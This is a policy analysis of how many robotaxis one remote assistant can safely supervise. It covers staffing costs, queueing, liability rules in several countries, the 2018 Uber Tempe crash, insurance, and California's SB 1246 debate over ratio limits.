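If slow help causes crashes, they are most likely to be rear-end collisions, because a car waiting for advice may be standing in a traffic lane. *Rise of the machines*, the insurers' study, reports that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. That is somewhat reassuring, but the reduction was much smaller than the 91 per cent drop in Waymos running into the vehicle ahead. The gap doesn't prove that waiting for help is dangerous, because a car has less control over the driver behind it than over its own braking.

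Comparing one year with another won't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the software, the streets and the size of the fleet change at the same time. Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to nearly 4,000 by September. If its crash rate changes over such a period, thinner supervision is only one possible reason. Comparing companies is no easier, because they use different cars in different cities and count their staff differently.

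A controlled trial would avoid these problems but would take far too long if it measured crashes. Suppose Waymo ran half its service at 40:1 and half at 80:1, with identical software, and the 80:1 ratio increased injury crashes by 5 per cent. To distinguish an increase that small from chance, each half would need at least 3,200 injury crashes. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each half would have to drive about 4.8 billion miles. Waymo drove about four million miles a week in February 2026, and at that pace the trial would last more than 45 years.

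Waits and wrong answers are much more common than injuries, so a company could measure them in weeks. It could compare how long cars stood in traffic lanes on busy and quiet shifts, and have a second person check a random sample of agents' answers. The results would show whether agents become slower or less accurate as they cover more cars, but not how many injuries a higher ratio causes.

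## How much money does a higher ratio save?

The cost of supervising one vehicle for an hour is a supervisor's hourly cost divided by the oversight ratio. Each step up in the ratio therefore saves less than the one before. The table uses two hourly costs, an illustrative $30 and €34.20 derived from French estimates.

| Ratio | Cost per vehicle-hour at $30 | Saving over the row above | Cost per vehicle-hour at €34.20 |
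|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $30.00 | – | €34.20 |
| 3:1 | $10.00 | $20.00 | €11.40 |
| 10:1 | $3.00 | $7.00 | €3.42 |
| 40:1 | $0.75 | $2.25 | €0.86 |
| 100:1 | $0.30 | $0.45 | €0.34 |

Raising the ratio from 1:1 to 10:1 saves $27 per vehicle-hour, but going from 40:1 to 100:1 saves only 45 cents, even though it removes 60 per cent of the remaining supervisors.

The euro figure comes from a January 2025 cost model by the French Ministry for Transportation. It assumes that a driver costs an employer €40,000 a year and a remote operator 1.25 times as much, or €50,000, because the job requires extra training. Each post needs three operators and €15,000 a year for equipment and premises, so it costs €165,000 a year. If each operator works the standard French year of 1,607 hours, the post costs about €34.20 per staffed hour.

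Hiring supervisors in a country with lower wages reduces the cost per vehicle-hour, just as raising the ratio does. If an overseas assistant costs $10 an hour (also an illustrative figure), a 40:1 ratio costs 25 cents per vehicle-hour, compared with 30 cents for a 100:1 ratio at $30 an hour. Raising the overseas ratio to 100:1 would save only another 15 cents. If Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of the total, cost $10 an hour and the American ones $30, keeping 70 agents on duty all year would cost $12.3 million, compared with $18.4 million if all of them cost $30.

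Even the higher sum is small for a service of Waymo's size. At 400,000 rides a week, it comes to 88 cents a ride, or about 18 cents a passenger mile if half the miles carry passengers. Doubling Waymo's ratio would halve that, saving 9 cents a passenger mile. A ride with a human driver costs about $2 a mile, according to The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up*. The saving would matter more if robotaxis had to compete with private cars, which cost their owners as little as 77 cents a mile.

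Small savings also add up in a large fleet. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. For a million cars in service 16 hours a day, saving 45 cents per vehicle-hour would be worth $2.6 billion a year. But cheaper cars would save more. Waymo has cut the cost of a vehicle from over $100,000 to around $70,000. A $30,000 reduction saves about $1.03 per vehicle-hour when spread over five years at 16 hours a day.

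### The other people a driverless fleet needs

A taxi driver also cleans the car, helps passengers and deals with crashes. For *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) interviewed 13 experts to find out who does these jobs in a robotaxi service. Service technicians clean the cars, start up the software and download data. Mechanics repair the cars and their sensors, and field support agents go out to incidents. Remote assistants respond to passengers as well as cars. Some companies also employ dispatchers to spread the fleet across the city.

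In a 2026 study in *Systems Engineering*, the same three researchers found that automation splits some of the driver's tasks among several roles, combines others into new or larger jobs, and creates extra work supporting the technology (Salvador, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, 2026). The study doesn't estimate how many workers the industry will need. Some of the new work may go to former drivers. In Nashville, where Lyft offers Waymo rides through its app, drivers are starting to clean, maintain and reposition robotaxis (The Irish Times, *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt*, 2026).

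The next table prices this work at $30 an hour for cars that are in service 16 hours a day.

| Work | Assumption | Cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 40 cars per assistant | $0.75 |
| Crashes and police | 120 cars per person | $0.25 |
| Customer support | Two rides an hour; one in 20 leads to a five-minute call | $0.25 |
| Preparing, cleaning and checking cars | One hour per car per day | $1.88 |
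| Vehicle recovery | Ten cars per field worker | $3.00 |
| Total | | $6.13 |

The last two assumptions come from the French ministry's model, and the rest are illustrative. The ministry's one hour a day covers preparation, sensor cleaning and technical checks, so plugging in cars and cleaning up after passengers could take extra time. Its field crew serves only ten vehicles, and a dense city fleet could probably operate with fewer field workers per car.

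On these figures, raising the remote assistance ratio from 40:1 to 100:1 cuts the labour bill by 7 per cent. Having each field worker cover 12 cars instead of ten would save slightly more. Remote assistance also appears to have been a small share of Cruise's labour costs in 2023. Cruise's 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, at 40 hours a week and $30 an hour, would have cost nearly $11 per vehicle-hour even if the cars ran day and night. Remote assistants would have accounted for only $1.50 to $2 of that.

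The French ministry also compares the total cost of a ten-car driverless service with that of the same service with drivers. A plus sign means the driverless version costs more.

| Cars per remote operator | With 3 cars per field worker | With 10 cars per field worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +91% | +63% |
| 2 | +36% | +8% |
| 3 | +17% | −11% |
| 5 | +3% | −26% |
| 10 | −9% | −37% |

Even with the smaller field crew, removing the driver saves money only at 3:1 or above, and 3:1 is the highest ratio China's guide allows. The table stops at 10:1, but the same arithmetic gives a saving of about 45 per cent at 40:1, and no ratio would save more than about 48 per cent. Real savings may be smaller, because drivers make up roughly four-fifths of the conventional service's cost in this model but just over half of an ordinary taxi's cost according to the IEA.

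Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) found a similar pattern with an American model in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. In their model, costs are very sensitive to staffing when each worker covers few vehicles, but companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. Whether robotaxis can compete depends most on how much of the time they are in use and how far they drive in a year. The model also predicts 57 to 76 per cent fewer frontline jobs if robotaxis replace taxis, with higher average wages in the jobs that remain.

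Companies describe their labour needs differently to different audiences. Justin Kintz, Waymo's head of public policy, told Fortune (2026) that the business brings "non-college and trades-work roles" to communities. WeRide told investors that a higher ratio was "making labor cost marginal". Both claims can be true if most of the remaining jobs are in depots and on the street.

### What WeRide and Pony AI tell investors

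When WeRide announced that it had raised its ratio from 10:1 to 40:1, it also said the total cost of owning and running its Chinese robotaxis had fallen by about 38 per cent in 2025. It credits the higher ratio, similar efficiency gains among its ground staff and cheaper vehicles, but doesn't say how much each contributed. WeRide has an interest in stressing the ratio, because investors want evidence that a loss-making company can become profitable as it grows.

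By WeRide's figures, a car in China averages 15 trips of about 5 km a day at roughly RMB2 per kilometre, which brings in about RMB150. If an assistant costs RMB50 an hour and the cars run for 16 hours a day, remote assistance costs RMB80 per car per day at 10:1 and RMB20 at 40:1. That improvement saves RMB60 a day, or about 40% of the fares, but going on to 100:1 would save only another RMB12. WeRide also hopes to reach 25 trips a day and expects fares to approach RMB3 per kilometre, which together would add about RMB225 a day to each car's fares.

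The saving looks much smaller relative to WeRide's overall finances. With 800 cars, moving from 10:1 to 40:1 would save about RMB17.5 million a year on the same assumptions, or around 1 per cent of the company's 2025 net loss of RMB1.65 billion. WeRide spent RMB1.37 billion on research and development that year.

A high ratio may not be necessary for profit where fares are high. WeRide says its Middle East subsidiary is already profitable, although one operator in Saudi Arabia reportedly covers only three cars. The subsidiary may also earn money from selling vehicles and services to partners, so its profit is weak evidence about the cost of running taxis.

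Pony AI's chief financial officer also stressed the ratio in the remarks carried by Longport, but gave no figure for what a higher one would save. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Pony AI had reached a profit per vehicle in two cities. Its adjusted net loss still grew by over 30 per cent in 2025, to RMB1.2 billion. A profit per vehicle can leave out research and head-office costs, which don't depend on how many cars an assistant covers.

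### Trucks with remote drivers

Remote driving can save labour only during the hours when trucks stand still. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues estimated this saving for the Dutch province of South Holland in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023). They used records of real trips to simulate about 124,000 truck tours a day and assigned 1 per cent of the tours to remote drivers.

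An average tour lasted 7.4 hours, but the truck was moving for only about 3.7 of them. While it loaded or unloaded, its remote driver could take another truck. This suggests a ratio of about two trucks per driver, before allowing for breaks and for many trucks setting off at once. Drivers needed up to three minutes to take over a truck and had to rest after at most 4.5 hours of driving. A truck waited if no driver was free.

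The table gives results for a nine-hour working day. Start times and takeover times vary a little between the rows.

| Remote drivers per truck | Ratio | Extra time to finish all tours | Saving in labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1:1 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 1.7:1 | Almost none | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2:1 | 5–10% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 3.3:1 | 86% | 44% |

The last saving follows from the paper's formula, which multiplies the number of drivers by the length of their working day. With 0.3 drivers per truck and a day 1.86 times as long, the wage bill is 0.3 × 1.86 = 0.56 of the original. Cutting the team from 0.5 to 0.3 drivers per truck therefore raises the wage bill slightly.

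Having fewer drivers than trucks also leaves trucks idle. At 0.3 drivers per truck, the average truck waited 142 minutes of the day for a driver. Madadi and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study that put the value of a truck's time at €38 an hour, which would make the wait cost about €90 per truck. That rate is somewhat too high for an empty cab because it includes a driver's wage, but the paper's savings estimate leaves out the cost of idle trucks altogether.

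Longer opening hours helped a great deal, because departures were more spread out and fewer trucks needed a driver at the same moment. When the remote driving centre worked around the clock, 250 drivers could handle 800 trucks, a ratio of 3.2 trucks per driver (3.2:1). Trucks waited 4 to 12 minutes on average, and labour costs fell by 67 per cent.

### When waiting costs more than wages

Employing too few remote assistants can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier staffing example, 3,000 cars each need a minute of help once an hour, and 57 assistants keep the waits short. If each assistant costs $30 an hour and each car loses $25 in fares per hour of waiting, the Erlang C formula gives these hourly costs for the whole fleet.

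| People on duty | Ratio | Average wait | Wages | Lost fares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 53:1 | 2 seconds | $1,710 | $44 | $1,754 |
| 56 | 54:1 | 3 seconds | $1,680 | $64 | $1,744 |
| 54 | 56:1 | 7 seconds | $1,620 | $148 | $1,768 |
| 52 | 58:1 | 21 seconds | $1,560 | $437 | $1,997 |
| 51 | 59:1 | 50 seconds | $1,530 | $1,050 | $2,580 |

Counting both wages and lost fares, the cheapest team has 56 people. Dropping from 57 to 51 would save $180 an hour in wages but lose about $1,000 an hour in fares. At quiet times a waiting car loses less, because it might have had no passenger anyway. If each hour of waiting cost only $5, the cheapest team would have 53 people. These calculations leave out surges in requests, which would require a larger team.

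The French ministry's model assumes that the whole service pauses whenever every remote operator is busy, so the cost depends on how much pausing the provider will accept. If each of the ten cars needs help once an hour and the provider accepts pauses 10 per cent of the time, two remote operators and one field worker are enough, and the service costs 24 per cent less than one with drivers. If the provider accepts pauses only 0.01 per cent of the time, the service needs four remote operators and three field workers, and costs 19 per cent more than one with drivers. If each car needs help only once every ten hours, two remote operators and two field workers are enough to meet that stricter limit, and the service costs 13 per cent less than one with drivers.

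Extra remote staff can't move a car that has lost power. In San Francisco on 4 July 2026, fireworks and traffic jams held up robotaxis until many of their batteries ran flat, which made the jams worse, according to *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). The mayor, Daniel Lurie, then urged members of Congress to regulate the industry. An operator that had saved money on field crews would have taken longer to clear those cars.

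Losing permission to operate, as Baidu did in Wuhan, can cost a company far more than it saves by having fewer assistants. For 600 cars in service 16 hours a day, moving from 40:1 to 100:1 would reduce the assistants on duty from 15 to six and save $4,320 a day. If each car earns $25 an hour, a one-day suspension loses $240,000 in fares, as much as the higher ratio saves in 56 days. A 90-day suspension would cancel nearly 14 years of savings, though the company would avoid some costs, such as electricity, while the cars were idle.

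The company's calculation also leaves out the cost to other road users. If each waiting car in the 3,000-car fleet also cost them $250 an hour in delays, the cheapest team for the city as a whole would have 62 people, a ratio of 48:1. The extra six people would cost the company $180 an hour, and most of the benefit would go to other road users.

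## How does liability affect the ratio an operator chooses?

An operator can save on wages by raising its oversight ratio, but if it has to pay for accidents and closer supervision prevents some of them, it also has a reason to limit the ratio. The illustrative model below shows how these two costs could balance. Its numbers do not represent any real company.

Suppose each human supervises N machines and costs w dollars an hour, so wages come to w/N per vehicle-hour. Each extra machine per human adds k dollars to the harm expected in a vehicle-hour, and the operator has to pay a share s of that harm. Then

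operator's cost per vehicle-hour = w/N + s·k·N

As N rises, wages fall and damages rise. The total is lowest where one more machine per human saves as much in wages as it adds in damages. That happens when w/N² = s·k, so

cheapest ratio = √(w ÷ (s·k))

The table uses w = $30 and k = $0.01.

| Share of the harm the operator pays | Cheapest ratio for the operator | Wages per vehicle-hour | Harm per vehicle-hour | Wages plus harm |
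|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55:1 | $0.55 | $0.55 | $1.10 |
| Half | 77:1 | $0.39 | $0.77 | $1.16 |
| A quarter | 110:1 | $0.27 | $1.10 | $1.37 |
| A tenth | 173:1 | $0.17 | $1.73 | $1.90 |

Cutting the operator's share of the harm to a quarter doubles the ratio it chooses, because of the square root. Moving from 55:1 to 110:1 saves 27 cents in wages per vehicle-hour and adds 55 cents of harm. An operator that pays for a quarter of the harm bears only 14 of those 55 cents, so it profits from the move while other people bear the remaining 41.

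### Where the model breaks down

Nobody has measured k, and one cent may be too high. At a ratio of 55:1, a k of one cent implies 55 cents of harm per vehicle-hour. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 75,000 hours at 20 mph. Thin supervision alone would have to cause about $41,000 of harm for every injury crash, whatever caused the crash. That seems unlikely because Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car, although blocked roads and delayed ambulances also count as harm.

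If k were a tenth of a cent, an operator that paid for everything would choose 173:1. But in the earlier example of 3,000 cars, each car needs one minute of help per hour, so one person could cover at most 60. The workload would then limit the ratio, and liability would make no difference.

The model also assumes that harm rises steadily with each extra machine. But when assistants share a queue, waits stay short until the team is almost always busy, then lengthen sharply. In the 3,000-car example, raising the cost of an hour's wait from $5 to $275 increased the cheapest team only from 53 people to 62, which lowered the ratio from 57:1 to 48:1. Under the square-root formula, the ratio would have changed more than sevenfold. If real harm rises the way waits do, even a large change in liability might add only a few people to each shift.

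An operator's costs aren't always a fixed share of the harm. A small company can't pay out more than it owns, so it may worry too little about a rare disaster. The risk of losing a permit has the opposite effect. If each dollar of harm cost the operator two dollars, including lost business, s would be 2 and the cheapest ratio would fall to 39:1.

### Who pays for a crash

The share an operator pays depends on whom the victim can claim from and what the victim has to prove.

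| Rule | Who pays the victim first | What the victim has to show | Who may bear the cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: liability of the vehicle's keeper | The keeper or its insurer | That operating the vehicle caused the harm | The manufacturer |
| Britain: insurer-first compensation | The vehicle's insurer | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The manufacturer or another party at fault |
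| United States: negligence and product claims | The company or its insurer | Carelessness or a defect | Other companies at fault |
| European Union: product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm | Other companies in the supply chain |

Germany comes closest to making the operator pay for everything. A vehicle's keeper, which for a robotaxi would normally be the company running it, is strictly liable for injuries and property damage arising from its operation. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, explains that the only exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a fault in the automation. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without having to find out how many cars the technical supervisor was covering.

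German law holds the technical supervisor liable only for a proven breach of duty that was at least negligent, whereas it presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver can show otherwise.

A German operator would still pay less than the full cost of having few supervisors per vehicle. The keeper's liability covers injuries and damaged property, so passengers on a bus stuck behind a stranded robotaxi would have little to claim for. Liability is also capped, at €10 million for injuries in automated driving, which is double the usual limit. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. Much of the cost may therefore stay with the keeper's insurer, which could pass it on through premiums.

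In Britain, the 2018 provision *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover what it paid from whoever was at fault. For a fleet with nobody in charge on board, the licensed no-user-in-charge operator will probably arrange the insurance, according to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025).

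The operator would also keep ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing journeys if it outsourced the remote work, even to a call centre with too few staff. Regulators will be able to issue compliance notices, impose financial penalties and suspend an authorisation, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) sets out. These penalties could make poor supervision expensive even when nobody has a claim for damages.

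California's rules deal mainly with whether a company can pay court judgments. Manufacturers must show they can do so with insurance, self-insurance or a surety bond, according to the law firm Covington. Since July 2026, they have also had to respond within 72 hours to police notices of noncompliance with traffic law. The notices don't compensate anyone, but a series of them could help the DMV or a victim's lawyer show a pattern of noncompliance.

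In the United States, ordinary negligence and product law usually determine whether the company is liable. Employers generally have to pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness at work. A company could therefore be liable for an agent who wrongly tells a car that a school bus is not loading, whether that agent covers ten cars or fifty. The ratio matters more when a victim claims that help came too late. The victim would have to show that a reasonable company would have had more people on duty and that a quicker answer would have prevented the harm.

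Under negligence law, an operator's liability depends on whether courts consider its ratio reasonable, rather than being a fixed share of the harm. In the model, if courts treated any ratio up to 80:1 as reasonable, an operator would choose 80:1, paying 38 cents in wages per vehicle-hour and no damages. If courts instead demanded 20:1, complying would cost $1.50. It would be cheaper to ignore the standard, run at 55:1 and pay for all the harm, at a total of $1.10. A negligence rule works best when the court chooses a sensible ratio, but courts know even less about k than operators do. *Liability for Robots* analyses combinations of negligence and strict liability, which could make an operator take care without relying entirely on the court's choice.

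American courts have given operators little guidance on how many cars one assistant may reasonably cover. In 2022, Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future* predicted that judges would improvise case by case, and no widely reported judgment has since settled the question. Without a ruling, a company may feel safest with a ratio close to its competitors'. If they have about 40 cars per assistant, a company with 80 would have more to explain to a jury. Most companies also keep their ratios secret, which makes it harder for a victim to argue that one company's ratio is unusual.

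In a product claim, the victim has the separate difficulty of finding a defect in a complex system. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* predicted that this part of the law would become extremely hard to apply to driverless vehicles.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier by expressly treating software as a product and lightening the victim's burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to show. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. In May 2026, Germany's version was still a ministry draft.

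The directive's effect on the ratio depends on whether the operator develops its own driving system. Waymo does, so moving the cost from operator to developer would mostly move it within the same company. An operator that buys its cars from someone else could gain more. If it could pass half the damages to the manufacturer, its cheapest ratio in the model would rise from 55:1 to 77:1. The manufacturer would then have a reason to limit the ratio, perhaps in the sales contract.

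Strict liability for manufacturers might also improve safety less than it appears to. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds that it would leave accident risks roughly where they would be with no liability. If two similar automated cars collide and each suffers $10,000 of damage, each side bears its own $10,000 when there is no liability. If each side has to pay for the other's damage, each still bears $10,000. Neither faces the full $20,000 that more care could have saved. This result assumes that most vehicles are automated, but today's robotaxis mix with pedestrians and human drivers, so strict liability would affect their operators more than it does in Shavell's model.

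### The Uber safety driver

Blame can also fall on the supervisor. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona.

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. In September and October 2017 it merged the two jobs, which changed the ratio from two people per car to one. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise still used two people per car.

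The investigators found fault with both the driver and the company. The driver had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up only about one second before it. Records showed her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app, and the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

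The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Uber seldom checked the recordings of its drivers, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

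The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyer told the judge that without a second employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that her only job had been to watch the road.

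*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, reposted on Memex, applies the term to the Uber safety driver, the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet.

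The Uber case fits the idea only in part. The driver had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds, so she had substantial control. But Uber had removed the second person and the back-up braking, and it relied on one employee to stay alert through a monotonous job. Uber also drove the same routes repeatedly, and the driver had completed this one 73 times in automated mode.

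A remote assistant responsible for forty cars would fit Elish's description better. The assistant sees a few camera views for a few seconds and does not control how many requests arrive. If prosecutors or the public blamed the assistant for a wrong answer that killed someone, the company would have less reason to ask whether its ratio had left the assistant enough time to look. The company would probably still have to pay damages for its employee's mistake, so blaming the assistant would mainly affect the company's reputation and its risk of prosecution.

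Staff who fear prosecution may work more slowly, which would force the company to hire more of them. They may also ask for more money, which in the model has the perverse effect of giving each person more machines to supervise. If their hourly cost rose from $30 to $40, the cheapest ratio would rise from 55:1 to 63:1.

Other rules put less of the burden on the individual. In Germany a victim has little need to pursue the technical supervisor, because the vehicle's keeper has to pay anyway. Britain will be able to require operators to name a person responsible for the information they give to regulators. That person may be liable if the company withholds safety information or gives misleading answers, but has a defence if they took proper care. This puts some of the personal risk on management rather than on whoever is on shift.

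### Why companies prefer assistants to drivers

Companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid remote drivers, since a person driving one car can't drive another. Liability is a second reason. A remote driver in Germany counts as the vehicle's driver, so the presumption of fault would probably apply, but it doesn't apply to a technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre for the same car.

In Britain, how a victim gets paid could depend on whether a remote human was steering. The insurer-first rule covers accidents that a vehicle causes while driving itself. If a remote human was steering, as in Tesla's three reported crashes, the victim would probably have to show that this person was at fault and claim through ordinary motor insurance. The Department for Transport therefore says that fleet policies may need to cover remote human intervention as well as automated driving.

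British law could discourage close supervision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in driving". If a company gave each supervisor five cars and told them to brake in an emergency, its cars could fall outside the legal definition of self-driving. A company whose assistants each covered forty cars and waited for requests would not have this problem.

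A job title alone is unlikely to protect a company in court, because a judge can look at what the worker did. The Department for Transport expects remote assistance not to be "safety critical" and wants the automated driving system to keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would be hard to defend as assistance that wasn't safety critical, because it set a stopped car moving again.

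The incentive may still change what companies let their staff do. Briefly driving a car remotely at walking pace could clear a blocked lane faster than sending the car a series of suggestions. But a company that wants to be able to say its staff never drive may prefer to leave the car where it is and send someone to it.

### What an insurer could require

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability. Suppose an operator pays a flat premium of $1 per vehicle-hour whatever its ratio. Until the policy comes up for renewal, assigning more cars to each supervisor saves wages without adding to the damages the operator pays, so the model no longer gives an upper limit on the ratio. If the insurer instead charged one cent per vehicle-hour for each car a supervisor covers, the premium would match the expected harm and the operator would return to 55:1.

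An insurer could get a similar result by making the operator pay the first part of every claim, or by raising the premium after a bad year. It could also write a maximum ratio into the policy, as long as it defined which cars and staff to count. A limit on how long cars wait for an answer might be easier to enforce.

Insurers may not get the data they would need to price supervision. Draft United Nations guidelines would require an automated vehicle to record when it starts and stops driving itself, when a human brakes or steers, and when it detects a collision. They would not require it to record how many other vehicles the remote assistant was covering or how long a request for help had been waiting. That information is in the operator's own logs. The British government is considering a rule that would keep the vehicle's records for 39 months, long enough to cover the three-year limit for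 injury claims, but the proposal does not include records of the assistant's workload.

Insurers have so far asked mainly for things more basic than a limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor. DWF's *Clearing the road ahead* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls for time-stamped data showing whether a car was driving itself, and expects operators to need separate cover against cyber-attacks. Insurance Times reports that British insurers want more detail on liability before they can design policies and price them fairly. Neither source mentions a limit on vehicles per supervisor.

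Some operators may never face an insurer's conditions, because California lets a company insure itself if it can show that it has the means. A large self-insured company bears its own losses, which brings it closer to the first row of the model's table, but no outside underwriter checks its staffing.

### Has liability changed a real ratio?

There is no public evidence that a lawsuit, a damages payment or an insurer's terms have changed any operator's ratio. The nearest case is Uber, which resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, an arrangement it had dropped a year earlier. But the NTSB describes the change as part of an overhaul that followed internal and external safety reviews. By then Uber had also lost permission to test in Arizona, and a death had damaged its reputation. Any of these could have prompted the change without the settlement.

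Baidu's return to safety drivers on some cars in Wuhan is even weaker evidence, because it followed an official investigation. WeRide's ratios differ widely between China and Saudi Arabia, but its permits, fleet sizes and experience also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of liability.

The rules that would best show how liability affects the ratio have barely begun to operate. In April 2026, Germany's vehicle authority reported that no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit. By February, Britain had not published its list of vehicles covered by the insurer-first rule. Its passenger permits have been available since May, but by late July the government had not responded to the evidence it collected on operator licensing and insurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government had asked, among other things,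 what should determine how many vehicles a remote assistant may support at once.

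## Should the law set a number, a performance standard or a duty to disclose?

California's legislature spent much of 2026 debating how many robotaxis one remote worker may cover. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, began with a limit of three (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246*, 2026) but became law without a ratio (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Remote staff | Technicians who go to the scene |
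|---|---|---|
| 7 April | At most three robotaxis per person | Must arrive within 10 minutes |
| 22 June | At most five robotaxis per person | Must set off immediately; the DMV sets maximum arrival times |
| 1 July | No ratio; staff must be able to respond immediately to all calls and incidents | Must set off immediately; the DMV issues guidelines on arrival times |
| 30 September (signed) | No ratio; communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions | As on 1 July |

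The law applies from 1 July 2028. Communications capacity may mean only the links between cars and staff. If so, a company could comply with enough bandwidth for 500 sessions but only 70 people to handle them.

### A fixed number

Senator Dave Cortese argued that emergency crews can't wait for understaffed remote teams whose members each cover dozens of vehicles. *No Driver, No Oversight*, from his office, adds that companies are deploying the cars faster than the state can oversee them. A ratio is a simple remedy because an inspector can check it by counting the people at their desks and the cars on the road, and it prevents a company from thinning out its staff to please investors.

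A low ratio also guarantees spare staff for emergencies. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars that each need a minute of help per hour, a 5:1 limit would put 600 people on duty. Ordinary requests would occupy 50 of them, and a fivefold surge would occupy about 250. In the same surge, the team of 57 that normally keeps waits short would leave about 2,300 cars stuck.

The main objection to a fixed ratio is that it ignores how often the cars need help. For Waymo's February fleet, a 5:1 limit would have meant 600 people on duty instead of 70. If better software halved the requests for help, Waymo would still need 600 people, so it would save nothing on wages. At $30 an hour, the extra staff would cost about $139 million a year, or $6.70 a ride. If higher fares sent passengers back to human-driven cars, injuries could rise, because by Waymo's comparison those cars have about three more injury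 crashes per million miles than its own.

The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) recommended removing the ratio, arguing that vehicles will keep improving and that the research behind 5:1 suggests higher ratios are still safe. That research, an experiment by Bogg and Birrell, tested continuous monitoring, so it doesn't support either side's case about assistants who only answer requests.

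A limit that rises with proven performance would partly answer the objection. A regulator could start a new service at 10:1 and allow 20:1 after six months of prompt, accurate answers to the cars' requests for help. It should not reward a company just because its cars ask less often. Koopman warns that counting requests harms safety if companies are under pressure to minimise them, because a car that should have asked may carry on instead.

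### A performance standard

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, told the Assembly committee that the law should contain no staffing ratio. It wanted legislators to wait to see how California's 30-second rule for emergency calls worked. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, lists the ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates". It also objects that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants the same way. That objection is fair because the two jobs allow very different ratios.

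A maximum waiting time avoids this problem, because a company can employ fewer people as soon as better software makes its cars need less help. But the 30-second rule is a poor test of the idea, because it doesn't apply to requests for help from the cars themselves.

A time limit assessed monthly can miss a serious failure. The 3,000-car fleet sends about 2.16 million requests in a 30-day month, so a rule that staff must answer 99 per cent of them within 30 seconds would allow about 21,600 late answers. The company could leave 2,000 cars stranded for an evening and still comply if the rest of the month went well. Applying the limit to each hour and capping the longest wait would catch that failure.

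A time limit can also be too strict. The July version of SB 1246 required remote staff to be able to respond immediately to "all calls and incidents", which no team smaller than the fleet could guarantee. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, set a more realistic standard for technicians, requiring them to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90 per cent of the time. The Assembly committee still considered a maximum arrival time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable. That objection doesn't apply to remote staff, because they don't travel to the scene.

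The regulator also needs reliable data. It can check how quickly a company answers its emergency line by calling at four in the morning, and the monthly figures on emergency calls that San Francisco has requested would also help. Only the company's logs show how long cars waited, so a regulator could demand the complete logs for hours that it picks at random.

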